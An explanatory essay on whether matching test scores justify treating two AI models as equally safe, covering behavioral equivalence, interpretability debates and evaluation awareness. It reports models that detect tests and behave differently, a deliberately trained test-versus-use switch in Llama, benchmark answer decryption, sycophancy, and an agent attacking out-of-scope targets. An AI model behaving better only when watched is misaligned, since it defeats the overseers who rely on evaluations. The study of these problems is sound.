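# Does equal behavior on tests justify ignoring differences inside AI models?

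## What it means for two models to behave alike and differ inside

Two AI models behave alike when they give the same answers to the same inputs, and they differ inside when they compute those answers in different ways. Models that behave alike can still differ inside, which matters to anyone who has tested one model for safety and wants to apply the result to another. This situation is common because developers regularly retrain, compress, combine and replace their models.

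On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, a model used for everyday ChatGPT conversations, with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, compares the old and new models on deliberately difficult prompts and reports the share of responses that stay within policy. Sol scored 0.959 on violent wrongdoing, against its predecessor's 0.967, and 0.934 on self-harm, against 0.937. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two models in six of eight categories of disallowed content. Sol did worse on gore and sexual content, and on self-harm in long simulated conversations, where it scored 0.901 against its predecessor's 0.967.

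Suppose those three exceptions had not occurred and every safety score had stayed the same. A hospital that uses the model asks whether the old safety verdict still holds. An earlier OpenAI update gives some reason to be careful about saying yes. In April 2025 the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after its standard evaluations looked good and a small trial group of users liked it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off. A test of outputs alone could have caught the problem. The case is therefore evidence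 about gaps in testing, and it doesn't show whether examining the inside of the model would have helped.

### Weights, layers and representations

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between neurons has a strength, a number called a weight. An input such as a sentence enters the first layer as numbers. Each layer uses its weights to transform what it receives, then passes the result on. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

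A representation is the pattern of activity inside a model that stands for an input as the model turns it into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These features emerge without a programmer writing them, as a training algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights to reduce its mistakes.

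Pre-training, the first stage of training, exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and produces a general base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Model merging uses no new examples. It combines the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging the weights at the same position in each.

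Two networks can behave identically and differ inside even if each has only one input, one middle neuron and one output. Such a network has two weights, and its output is the input multiplied by both. If network A has the weights 2 and 3 and network B has the weights 1 and 6, both multiply every input by 6. But when the input is 1, the middle neuron's value is 2 in network A and 1 in network B, so the two networks represent the same input differently.

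The comparison is harder in a real network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to measure how similar networks are, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that internal activity, unlike outputs, has no fixed meaning. Two image classifiers both have an output for "cat", but the twelfth neuron of one need not correspond to the twelfth neuron of the other. Klabunde and colleagues also note that if two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, can come from either similar or different representations.

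### The ladder of sameness

Two models can be "the same" in at least four senses, and each stronger sense implies the weaker ones. In the table, f and g are the models and x₁ to xₙ are the n test items.

| Rung | What holds | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Same average score | The scores of f and g differ by no more than a stated tolerance | Running the test on both models |
| Same answer on each item | f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every item from 1 to n | Comparing the answers item by item |
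| Same output on every possible input | f(x) = g(x) for every x | A mathematical argument about how one model arose from the other |
| Same weights | Every weight in f equals its counterpart in g | Comparing the two files |

The weakest sense in which two models can behave alike is test equivalence, which means they score the same on a given set of tests, within a tolerance that the evaluator chooses and states. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) imagine a medical chatbot that should tell users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help. Successive versions do so in 85%, 90% and 20% of cases. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the step from 85% to 90% counts as no change and the step from 90% to 20% counts as a behavioral shift. With a tolerance below five points, both steps would count as shifts.

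Even with a tolerance of zero, two models with equal scores can answer differently. On a ten-question test, the old model might miss only question 3 and the new model only question 7, so both score 90%. If the questions are requests that a model should refuse, question 3 might be about picking a lock and question 7 about culturing a dangerous pathogen. The new model would then be much less safe than the old one, despite the equal scores.

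Two models that are each 90% accurate on a test may get exactly the same items right, or one may be right where the other is wrong on up to 20% of items. Even a high rate of agreement doesn't mean that they work alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) shows that two models with independent errors, each 90% accurate, will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items, and so agree on at least that many by chance. At 50% accuracy, both would be right on 25%.

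Real updates reshuffle answers in this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the open model Qwen 2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct. Its successor, Qwen 3, chose the howler monkey, although it scored four points higher on average. The study also used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In each of five updates between related models, the new version failed 10 to 17 problems that the old one had solved, even though its average accuracy across the study's tasks was higher. The old model's uncertainty predicted fairly well which multiple-choice answers would flip, but for code it was often little better than guessing.

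A single run can mislead, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. He counted a question as changed only if its share of correct answers moved by more than run-to-run variation would explain, which here meant at least two answers in ten. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, but while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved, 10.3% reliably deteriorated. Results got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. Both the improvements and the deteriorations exceeded what Cacioli found when he shuffled the version labels at random. For a second pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the deteriorations did not, so chance could explain them. All four models are small by current standards, and the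 size of the effect may differ in the largest models.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) offers an explanation for why gains and losses nearly cancel in models compressed by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. When a model answers correctly, it usually gives that answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, so a small disturbance seldom changes it. Wrong answers usually lead by less and change more often. On a question with four options, a changed wrong answer has a chance of about one in three, or somewhat better, of becoming correct. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and compression changes 3 of the 75 correct answers and 9 of the 25 wrong ones, of which 3 become correct. The score is still 75, although 12 answers have changed.

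Item-by-item agreement rules all this out, but only for the items on the test. Klabunde and colleagues caution that two models may agree because the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify their differences. Agreement also depends on what counts as an answer, since two models can select the same option while one gives it a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.40. Cacioli compared his repeated runs with ordinary single-answer scoring and found that single-answer scoring had missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

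Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Testing can't establish this for language models, because they accept a practically unlimited number of inputs. But the way one model was made from another can guarantee equivalence, for example through a function-preserving change, which alters the weights but provably leaves every output the same. Networks A and B above are related by such a change, and these changes are also possible in full-sized networks.

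Two models with identical weights are the same network, but products built on them can still behave differently. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computation on each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk. Changing the prompt that accompanies a model can also change its answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks the correct answers gained and lost as developers revise that prompt, and the gains and losses can offset each other, leaving the total almost unchanged. Identical weights therefore support a claim of identical behavior only when the prompt, settings and surrounding software are also the same.

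### Three kinds of later change

A difference that no test has revealed may never matter. It starts to matter when one of three kinds of change happens after the test.

Two models that behave alike on tests may behave differently on new inputs, which is the most familiar way for an internal difference to show. Users ask things that the testers did not, and the inputs a model receives in use come to differ from those in its training or tests, which researchers call distribution shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models did equally well on held-out data similar to their training data, but their results diverged on tests designed to resemble practical use.

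The second possibility is that the weights change after testing. Developers keep fine-tuning models after release, customers fine-tune them for their own purposes, and engineers compress them to save money. People then use a modified version of the model that was tested. Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but the same training step can change their outputs by different amounts. Suppose a developer wants the output for input 1 to be 7 instead of 6, and applies one step of gradient descent, the standard training rule, which moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. With a step size of 0.1, A's weights become 2.3 and 3.2, and its output becomes 7.36. B's weights become 1.6 and 6.1, and its output becomes 9.76.

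Merging models can also expose the difference. A has the weights 2 and 3 and B has 1 and 6, so each multiplies its input by 6. Averaging them gives the weights 1.5 and 4.5, and the merged network multiplies by 6.75. If B's weights were −2 and −3, it would still multiply by 6, but averaging it with A would give two zeros, and the merged network would always output zero. These networks have only two weights, and experiments are needed to show how far networks with billions of weights behave the same way.

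How closely two models match determines which of these changes can make them behave differently. If they only agree on a test, a new input, fine-tuning or merging might do so. If they are functionally equivalent, no new input can, but fine-tuning or merging still could. If they have the same weights, they will also behave alike after fine-tuning or merging, provided that both undergo exactly the same procedure.

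### From a matching score to a claim about the future

The hospital therefore needs to know which rung of the ladder someone has established and what claim about future behavior they are drawing from it. According to D'Amour and colleagues, an ordinary held-out test supports an expectation about average performance on future data of the same sort. Claims that the new model will refuse the same individual requests, or that it will remain safe after a customer fine-tunes it, go beyond that.

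OpenAI's evidence for the August release concerned average scores, the weakest form of similarity in behavior, and it was weaker than the word "same" suggests. Showing that any difference is small requires a statistical bound on its size, and failing to detect a difference doesn't provide one. The extremism score, for example, fell from 0.943 to 0.906, yet the difference was not statistically significant. For the gravest risks, OpenAI relied on new tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities rather than on similarity. It ran these tests before giving the August models the same risk designations as the July versions of GPT-5.6.

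There are three main positions on what would justify treating two such models as equally safe. The first is that good enough tests of behavior suffice, because a model affects the world only through its outputs. The second is that we need to look inside the models, because, as Ciaperoni and colleagues argue, a finite set of tests reveals the symptoms of a change in a model but not its cause. The third is that we should put both models through the changes they are likely to meet, including unfamiliar inputs, further training and merging, and compare how they behave afterwards.

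## The case for judging models by behavior alone

People who would compare the hospital's old and new models by behavior alone point out that a message telling a patient to wait when she should call an ambulance can hurt her, whatever activity inside the model produced it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a corresponding view of safety research, in which the aim is to reduce harm, and knowing how a model works inside helps because it makes the model's behavior easier to predict and steer. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends this view to motives. He argues that an AI with alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it an opportunity to act against its operators.

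Many internal differences, like the one between networks A and B, don't affect behavior. In some settings, a network's hidden activity provably carries no information about its errors on a second task. Retraining a model from different random starting weights changes nearly all its final weights, so an evaluator who treated every internal difference as a reason for doubt could never apply one model's test results to another.

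For this argument, behavior has to include actions and their setting as well as text. Many current models work as agents, using software tools to send messages, move money or delete records for a user. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that the same command to delete a record may be harmless if the user authorized it and harmful if she didn't. Two agents could refuse the same requests even though one uses a tool limited to a single folder and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. An evaluator who scores only refusals would call them equal. But they differ in the permissions the user granted, which are outside the model, so examining the weights wouldn't reveal the difference.

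### Prediction as the test of internal evidence

If behavior is what counts, measuring a model's internals is worthwhile when it improves predictions of behavior. Researchers call an evaluation black-box if it uses only a model's outputs and white-box if it also uses the weights or internal activity. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much a white-box measurement can improve predictions. An auditor has a record of a model's answers, and perhaps the model's explanation of them, and wants to predict its yes-or-no answer to a new input. Adding the measurement can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the measurement gives about the new answer beyond what the auditor already has. If I is zero, there is no gain. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most five percentage points.

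Zhong and colleagues tested how much current white-box tools, which examine a model's internals, help an auditor predict its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a hidden rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a confident false one, methods that trace how strongly each fact influenced the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Several other well-known white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

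In a harder test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behavior. With ordinary chat, it found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, in which a second AI writes many varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

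These results support examining behavior first, but they don't show that doing so is enough. In the most resistant group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. All the main results also come from behaviors implanted in one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Still, people who want better internal tools also support comparing them with behavioral ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists, as a current research frontier, white-box techniques that can beat black-box baselines at finding and fixing flaws.

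### Greenblatt's argument from persuasion

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, defends the priority of behavior on different grounds. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), he asks what would persuade decision-makers that an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Acting on that evidence might be expensive if, for example, they had to withdraw the model. Suppose researchers have a tool that reads a model's internal activity and accurately reports what the model expects to happen. The tool indicates that a proposed action would have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. But no human can see how the action would lead to them, even after an explanation.

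Greenblatt doubts that decision-makers would take strong action on such a report, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. He has the same doubt about a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) that signals deception more often when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape. He thinks the evidence will convince enough people only if it rests at some point on bad behavior that many of them can understand.

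Greenblatt still sees several uses for internal evidence. Researchers might use it to find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, although he warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned. A company could also use a detector to test ways of removing misalignment, or to decide how closely its staff should supervise the model. In a footnote, he allows that internal evidence might be persuasive if behavior substantially supports it. For example, it could be enough if researchers could read a model's reasoning, found it malign, and found that the malign parts predicted what the model did.

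In a long discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, one reader called it a "vibe argument", a guess about what people find compelling, and suggested studying what evidence had led governments to act on tobacco or on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Greenblatt conceded that he should have spelled the argument out more. Another reader compared internal evidence to recordings of electrical activity in the brain, which doctors sometimes act on even when the patient shows no outward signs. Doctors trust those recordings because experience has linked certain patterns to illness, so the comparison fits Greenblatt's footnote quite well. A third reader suggested that confirmed cases of misbehavior would win internal methods more attention. Greenblatt agreed that such cases would make later readings more convincing, but thought the effect might be small unless there were many of them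 in models in actual use.

Another objection was that researchers wouldn't stop at a suspicious reading from a good probe. They would investigate and either produce behavioral evidence or discover a false alarm. Greenblatt replied that he often hears people propose internal tests with no such next step. He also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an opponent. Amodei attributes the lack of solid real-world evidence of AI deception to our inability to "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts.

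Greenblatt's argument is of limited help to the hospital, however, because it concerns how to convince people that a model is dangerous, and the hospital wants grounds for believing that its new model is as safe as the old one. Even if people always needed behavioral evidence to conclude that a model is dangerous, a lack of such evidence wouldn't show that the model is safe. Greenblatt himself points out that a misaligned AI could take harmful actions without leaving convincing evidence once those actions become too subtle for people to understand.

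### A strong and a modest version

The behavioral position has a strong and a modest version. In the strong version, once two models behave the same on the tests, their internals never matter. In the modest version, internals matter only through their effect on behavior, so the usual response to doubt is more and better testing. Suppose two models have equal scores, but a probe signals deception in one of them. Supporters of the strong version would ignore the signal, while supporters of the modest version would look for inputs on which the models behave differently.

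Greenblatt holds at most the modest version, since he values internal evidence as a way to get behavioral evidence and as private guidance for developers. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) comes closer to the strong version. It argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, which is research into how models compute their outputs, one can probably do better without it, above all when the problem is a deceptive AI. But this judgment about which tools work doesn't settle whether a hidden difference between two models could matter.

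*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) gives the position more qualified support. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, helped found the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that its most ambitious vision is probably dead. He used to think that only internal evidence could expose a deceptive AI, because such an AI can say whatever we want to hear, but faking its thoughts seems much harder. He now thinks internal methods have equally deep problems, and he suggests cleverer behavioral methods, such as asking many copies of a model the same questions and looking for inconsistencies. But he doesn't expect either kind of method to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, and he recommends combining them.

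None of these writers holds the strong version. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it remains disputed whether safety could ever be guaranteed without understanding a model's internals. Everyday practice can come closer to the strong version than these arguments do. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that laboratories compare a new model's scores with those of earlier versions or with fixed thresholds, and present the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

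*What Is AI Safety?* mentions notions of discrimination that depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions as well as on what it decides. If two lending models approve exactly the same people but only one uses applicants' race, only that one discriminates under such a notion. Anyone who defends judging models by behavior alone has to reject such notions or treat them as exceptions.

### The missing premise

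The claim that harm comes only through outputs covers every output a model will produce, but a test samples only a few of them. The hospital cares how often a model's responses to its patients' messages will do harm. A test can show at most that two models respond identically to a set of inputs chosen beforehand. To conclude from this that the models are equally safe, the hospital needs a further premise linking those inputs to its patients' messages.

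Suppose the old model never does harm, and the new one behaves identically except that it gives dangerous advice whenever a message mentions a hospital discharge. If one test prompt in 1,000 mentions a discharge, a random set of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of containing none, in which case the two models will agree on every item. But if half of the hospital's messages mention a discharge, the new model will give dangerous advice in reply to half of them. More generally, Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use unless some assumption connects the test inputs to the inputs in use.

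More testing helps only if the tests can reach the cases where a model fails. *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, 2026) describes an unsafe model that behaves exactly like a safe one in every situation the evaluator can create but fails elsewhere, so no number of such tests can tell the two apart. When tests can reach the failures, rarer failures take more tests to find. By Kaur's calculations, it takes 299 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a harm that occurs once in 100 responses, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. Detecting a difference between two models takes more prompts than catching a failure in one. If one model does harm in 1% of cases and the other in 0.5%, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

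The most familiar premise that would complete the argument is that the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive. If so, equal results on enough of them would support a claim about average harm. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the test prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

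A fair sample of topics won't be enough if the model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The hospital must then also assume that its model behaves the same way without those signs. Passing the tests can't establish this, because a model that behaves well only under test would pass them too. More sophisticated tests leave less room for such differences, but *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they don't logically exclude different behavior outside the conditions tested. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that ruling out deliberate pretense would make the step from safe to dangerous inputs much easier, but that dangerous inputs could still disrupt a model's obedience in ways that safe ones don't.

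The hospital can make some of the premises true by limiting how it uses the model. For example, it could restrict the model to questions about appointments and test both versions thoroughly on those. For agents, Li and Zhao propose a check outside the model that blocks any action beyond the user's permissions, so tests have fewer harmful actions to rule out. The hospital must also keep using the model it tested. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a reliability certificate, which lapses if the mix of tasks changes or the developer upgrades the model.

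Knowledge of how a model was made or how it works can also supply a premise. If a function-preserving change turned the old model into the new one, both give the same output on every input. Liu's list of possible links includes restrictions on what kinds of model are possible and trusted evidence from sources other than behavior. Someone who holds the modest version can accept both, because they support a prediction about behavior. Under the strong version, the hospital may consult only the tests it has already run, and it can't tell from those tests whether they cover the cases it will meet.

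## The case for looking inside

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that safety evaluations should judge how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. He was worried about models that try to deceive their testers. A model might do this because passing the test serves its own aims, or because it predicts what a deceptive AI would do and does the same. Either way, passing is poor evidence of how it will behave afterward. Catching such a model means outwitting a capable opponent, which Hubinger suspects could be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive.

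He worries less about tests of ability. If evaluators suspect that a model is hiding a skill, they can fine-tune it on tasks that need the skill. Training then corrects each failure, so the model could keep hiding the skill only by manipulating its own training. Fine-tuning doesn't expose a pretense of good behavior in the same way, because a model that only acts as if it shared its developers' aims gives the same answers as one that does, and there are no errors for training to correct. On this view, the hospital can trust equal scores for medical knowledge more than equal scores for honesty.

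In an understanding-based evaluation, a developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model its training produced, and why. Evaluators would demand more understanding for more capable models. Hubinger would keep behavioral tests too, partly because they might catch the first clearly deceptive model, which researchers could then study. But he fears that if passing an outside auditor's behavioral tests came to mean "safe", getting laboratories to check for anything more would be nearly impossible.

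### What a finite test leaves open

Two thought experiments from the debate over black-box tests show how a score can overstate or understate a model's danger. In both, evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first model is only a table of the exact test questions with expert answers, so it looks dangerous even though it couldn't answer any other question. The second has the dangerous knowledge but looks safe, because it detects test questions and sends them to a harmless component.

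Neither example is meant to be realistic, but anyone who dismisses them is relying on a belief about how real models work that didn't come from the test scores. The table is easy to detect because it will fail any question written after it was finished. The second model is harder to detect because it will also pass new questions if it can recognize them as part of a test.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes the problem of the second model as a theorem. A history, h, is the sequence of inputs and responses so far in an interaction. An evaluation regime, E, is a testing procedure, and H_E is the finite set of histories an evaluator can observe by following it. A hypothesis, θ, describes how the model would act in every possible history, including those outside the test. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a, given the history h and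 a signal z. The signal is any further information the model has about its situation.

Santos-Grueiro uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model's behavior depends on a signal statistically related to whether a test is under way. The signal might come from the formatting of a prompt or the instructions that precede a conversation. A model can meet this definition without intending to deceive, for example by relying on some habit of the test-writers.

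Each hypothesis implies a probability for every set of results that the test could produce. Hypotheses that imply the same probabilities for all of them form an indistinguishability set. Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior only on the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which behavior depends on z.
- At least two hypotheses agree on all of H_E but differ outside it.

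So no method of interpreting the test results can distinguish those two hypotheses better than guessing. The probability of a history depends on how likely the evaluator is to supply each input and how likely the model is to give each response, averaged over the signals that occur during tests. The evaluator's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption the model's are too, so every possible result is equally likely under both.

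The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. The conclusion would not apply if someone could show that no such pair of hypotheses exists, perhaps because the model is too simple to respond to z. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the result conditional. He also says that tests remain indispensable because they find failures and measure how well a model complies under the tested conditions. He does not claim that a model that passes is deceiving anyone.

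In his simulated example, an agent must cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but appear only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. A few tests without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but only an evaluator who suspected that guardrails mattered would have thought to run them.

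Santos-Grueiro also built such a switch into a real language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. He fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples to output one label for refusing when its instructions described a test and another for complying when they described real use. It chose the right label every time on new prompts. When he reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds.

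He presents the experiment as proof that such models can exist. He also argues that because one was easy to train, there is less reason to hope that training naturally favors simpler, unconditional behavior. This second point is weaker because the training examples spelled out the two-way behavior, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce it. The failure on reworded announcements also suggests that varying a test's wording can expose a switch this crude.

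### Whether the argument proves too much

Defenders of behavioral tests can reply that the theorem applies to all reasoning from experience. A medicine that helped every patient in a trial might harm the next one, but nobody concludes from this that trials are worthless. Santos-Grueiro agrees that philosophers of science have long known a finite set of observations fits more than one theory. If that were the only problem, the hospital would have no more reason to doubt its model than to doubt its medicines.

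Evaluation awareness makes a model's behavior depend on whether it is being tested. A restaurant inspector who always phones ahead learns how clean the kitchen is when the staff expect her. She won't learn about the other days from a hundred more announced visits. The drug trial has less of this problem because a pill's chemistry doesn't depend on whether anyone is recording the outcome.

A fair sample of patients' messages would deal with ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs, but not with this problem. Santos-Grueiro's notation separates the signal z from the history h, so two models could agree on every message during the test and disagree on the same messages in use. This requires only that something else reveal the test, such as a medical record with no earlier visits.

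Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far a model's behavior can differ between testing and use. Suppose the two settings are equally likely beforehand, and everything the model can observe gives it I nats of information about which one it is in. The probability of any kind of response can then differ between the settings by at most √(2I). With 0.005 nats, the limit is ten percentage points. If the model can always tell which setting it is in, I is about 0.69 nats and the formula gives a number above 1, so any difference is possible.

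The limit gives some support to behavioral testing, because testers can reduce the possible difference by making tests harder to recognize. But they would have to account for every cue available to the model, including cues they haven't thought of. Even a difference of ten percentage points would be far too large if the response were dangerous medical advice.

The objection about induction is partly correct, because the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular model behaves differently when it is being tested. Only evidence about actual models can show that.

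### Evaluation awareness in current models

Developers and outside testers have already discounted results for this reason. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 but withheld the full results of a test that gives models a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. According to the company's safety document, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 went further, working out which web-search test it was taking and decrypting the answers.

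Some recent models often show awareness that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the setting that allows the most reasoning, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

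More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next step in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, so the improvement did not depend on those tasks. However, this check removes only the awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

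Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation that seemed to leave internet access open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the test overstates the danger.

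One argument for looking inside models is that they often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an internal sign of testing in six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and took the average difference as the sign. They then compared the sign's strength on real conversations and on questions from an honesty test. At the best layer, it was stronger on the test question in more than 70% of such pairings for every model. Yet when the models answered 1,000 of the test questions, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint that it was aware of being tested. The sign's strength was also a poor predictor of which questions would prompt such a hint. Real conversations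 and test questions differ in style as well as purpose, so the measurement may partly reflect style.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a similar gap. After the researchers rewrote a set of prompts, Google's Gemma 2's accuracy at telling tests from real use fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the model's internal activity with the original prompts still separated test prompts from real-use prompts almost perfectly. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that it could no longer tell the difference.

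Anthropic now looks for unspoken awareness of being tested in its own audits. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a second AI scores whether that awareness shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behavior or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

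### Changing the internal sign of a test

Researchers can measure the effect of the internal sign by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity, or suppressing it, while the model is producing an answer. Heidari and colleagues strengthened the sign of testing in four of their models. Average stated awareness of being tested rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the model adapts its strategy to the test. The pattern therefore influences what these models write about being tested, but this doesn't yet show that it influences how safely they act.

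*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* includes a test of safety on a model with eight billion weights. Steering the model's internal sign of being tested changed the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, by 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Adding random patterns instead had no effect, so the change didn't come just from disturbing the model. Because the prompts stayed the same, this is direct evidence that a model's safety score can depend on whether it internally registers a test.

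The reported effects in larger models are mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of testing in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly, according to a passage discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes Anthropic's results as more cooperation with people trying to misuse the model, but little change in deception or power-seeking. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behavior had so far been modest. These findings make it unlikely that the models' good scores are mostly pretense, but they also show that the scores aren't fully independent of the testing.

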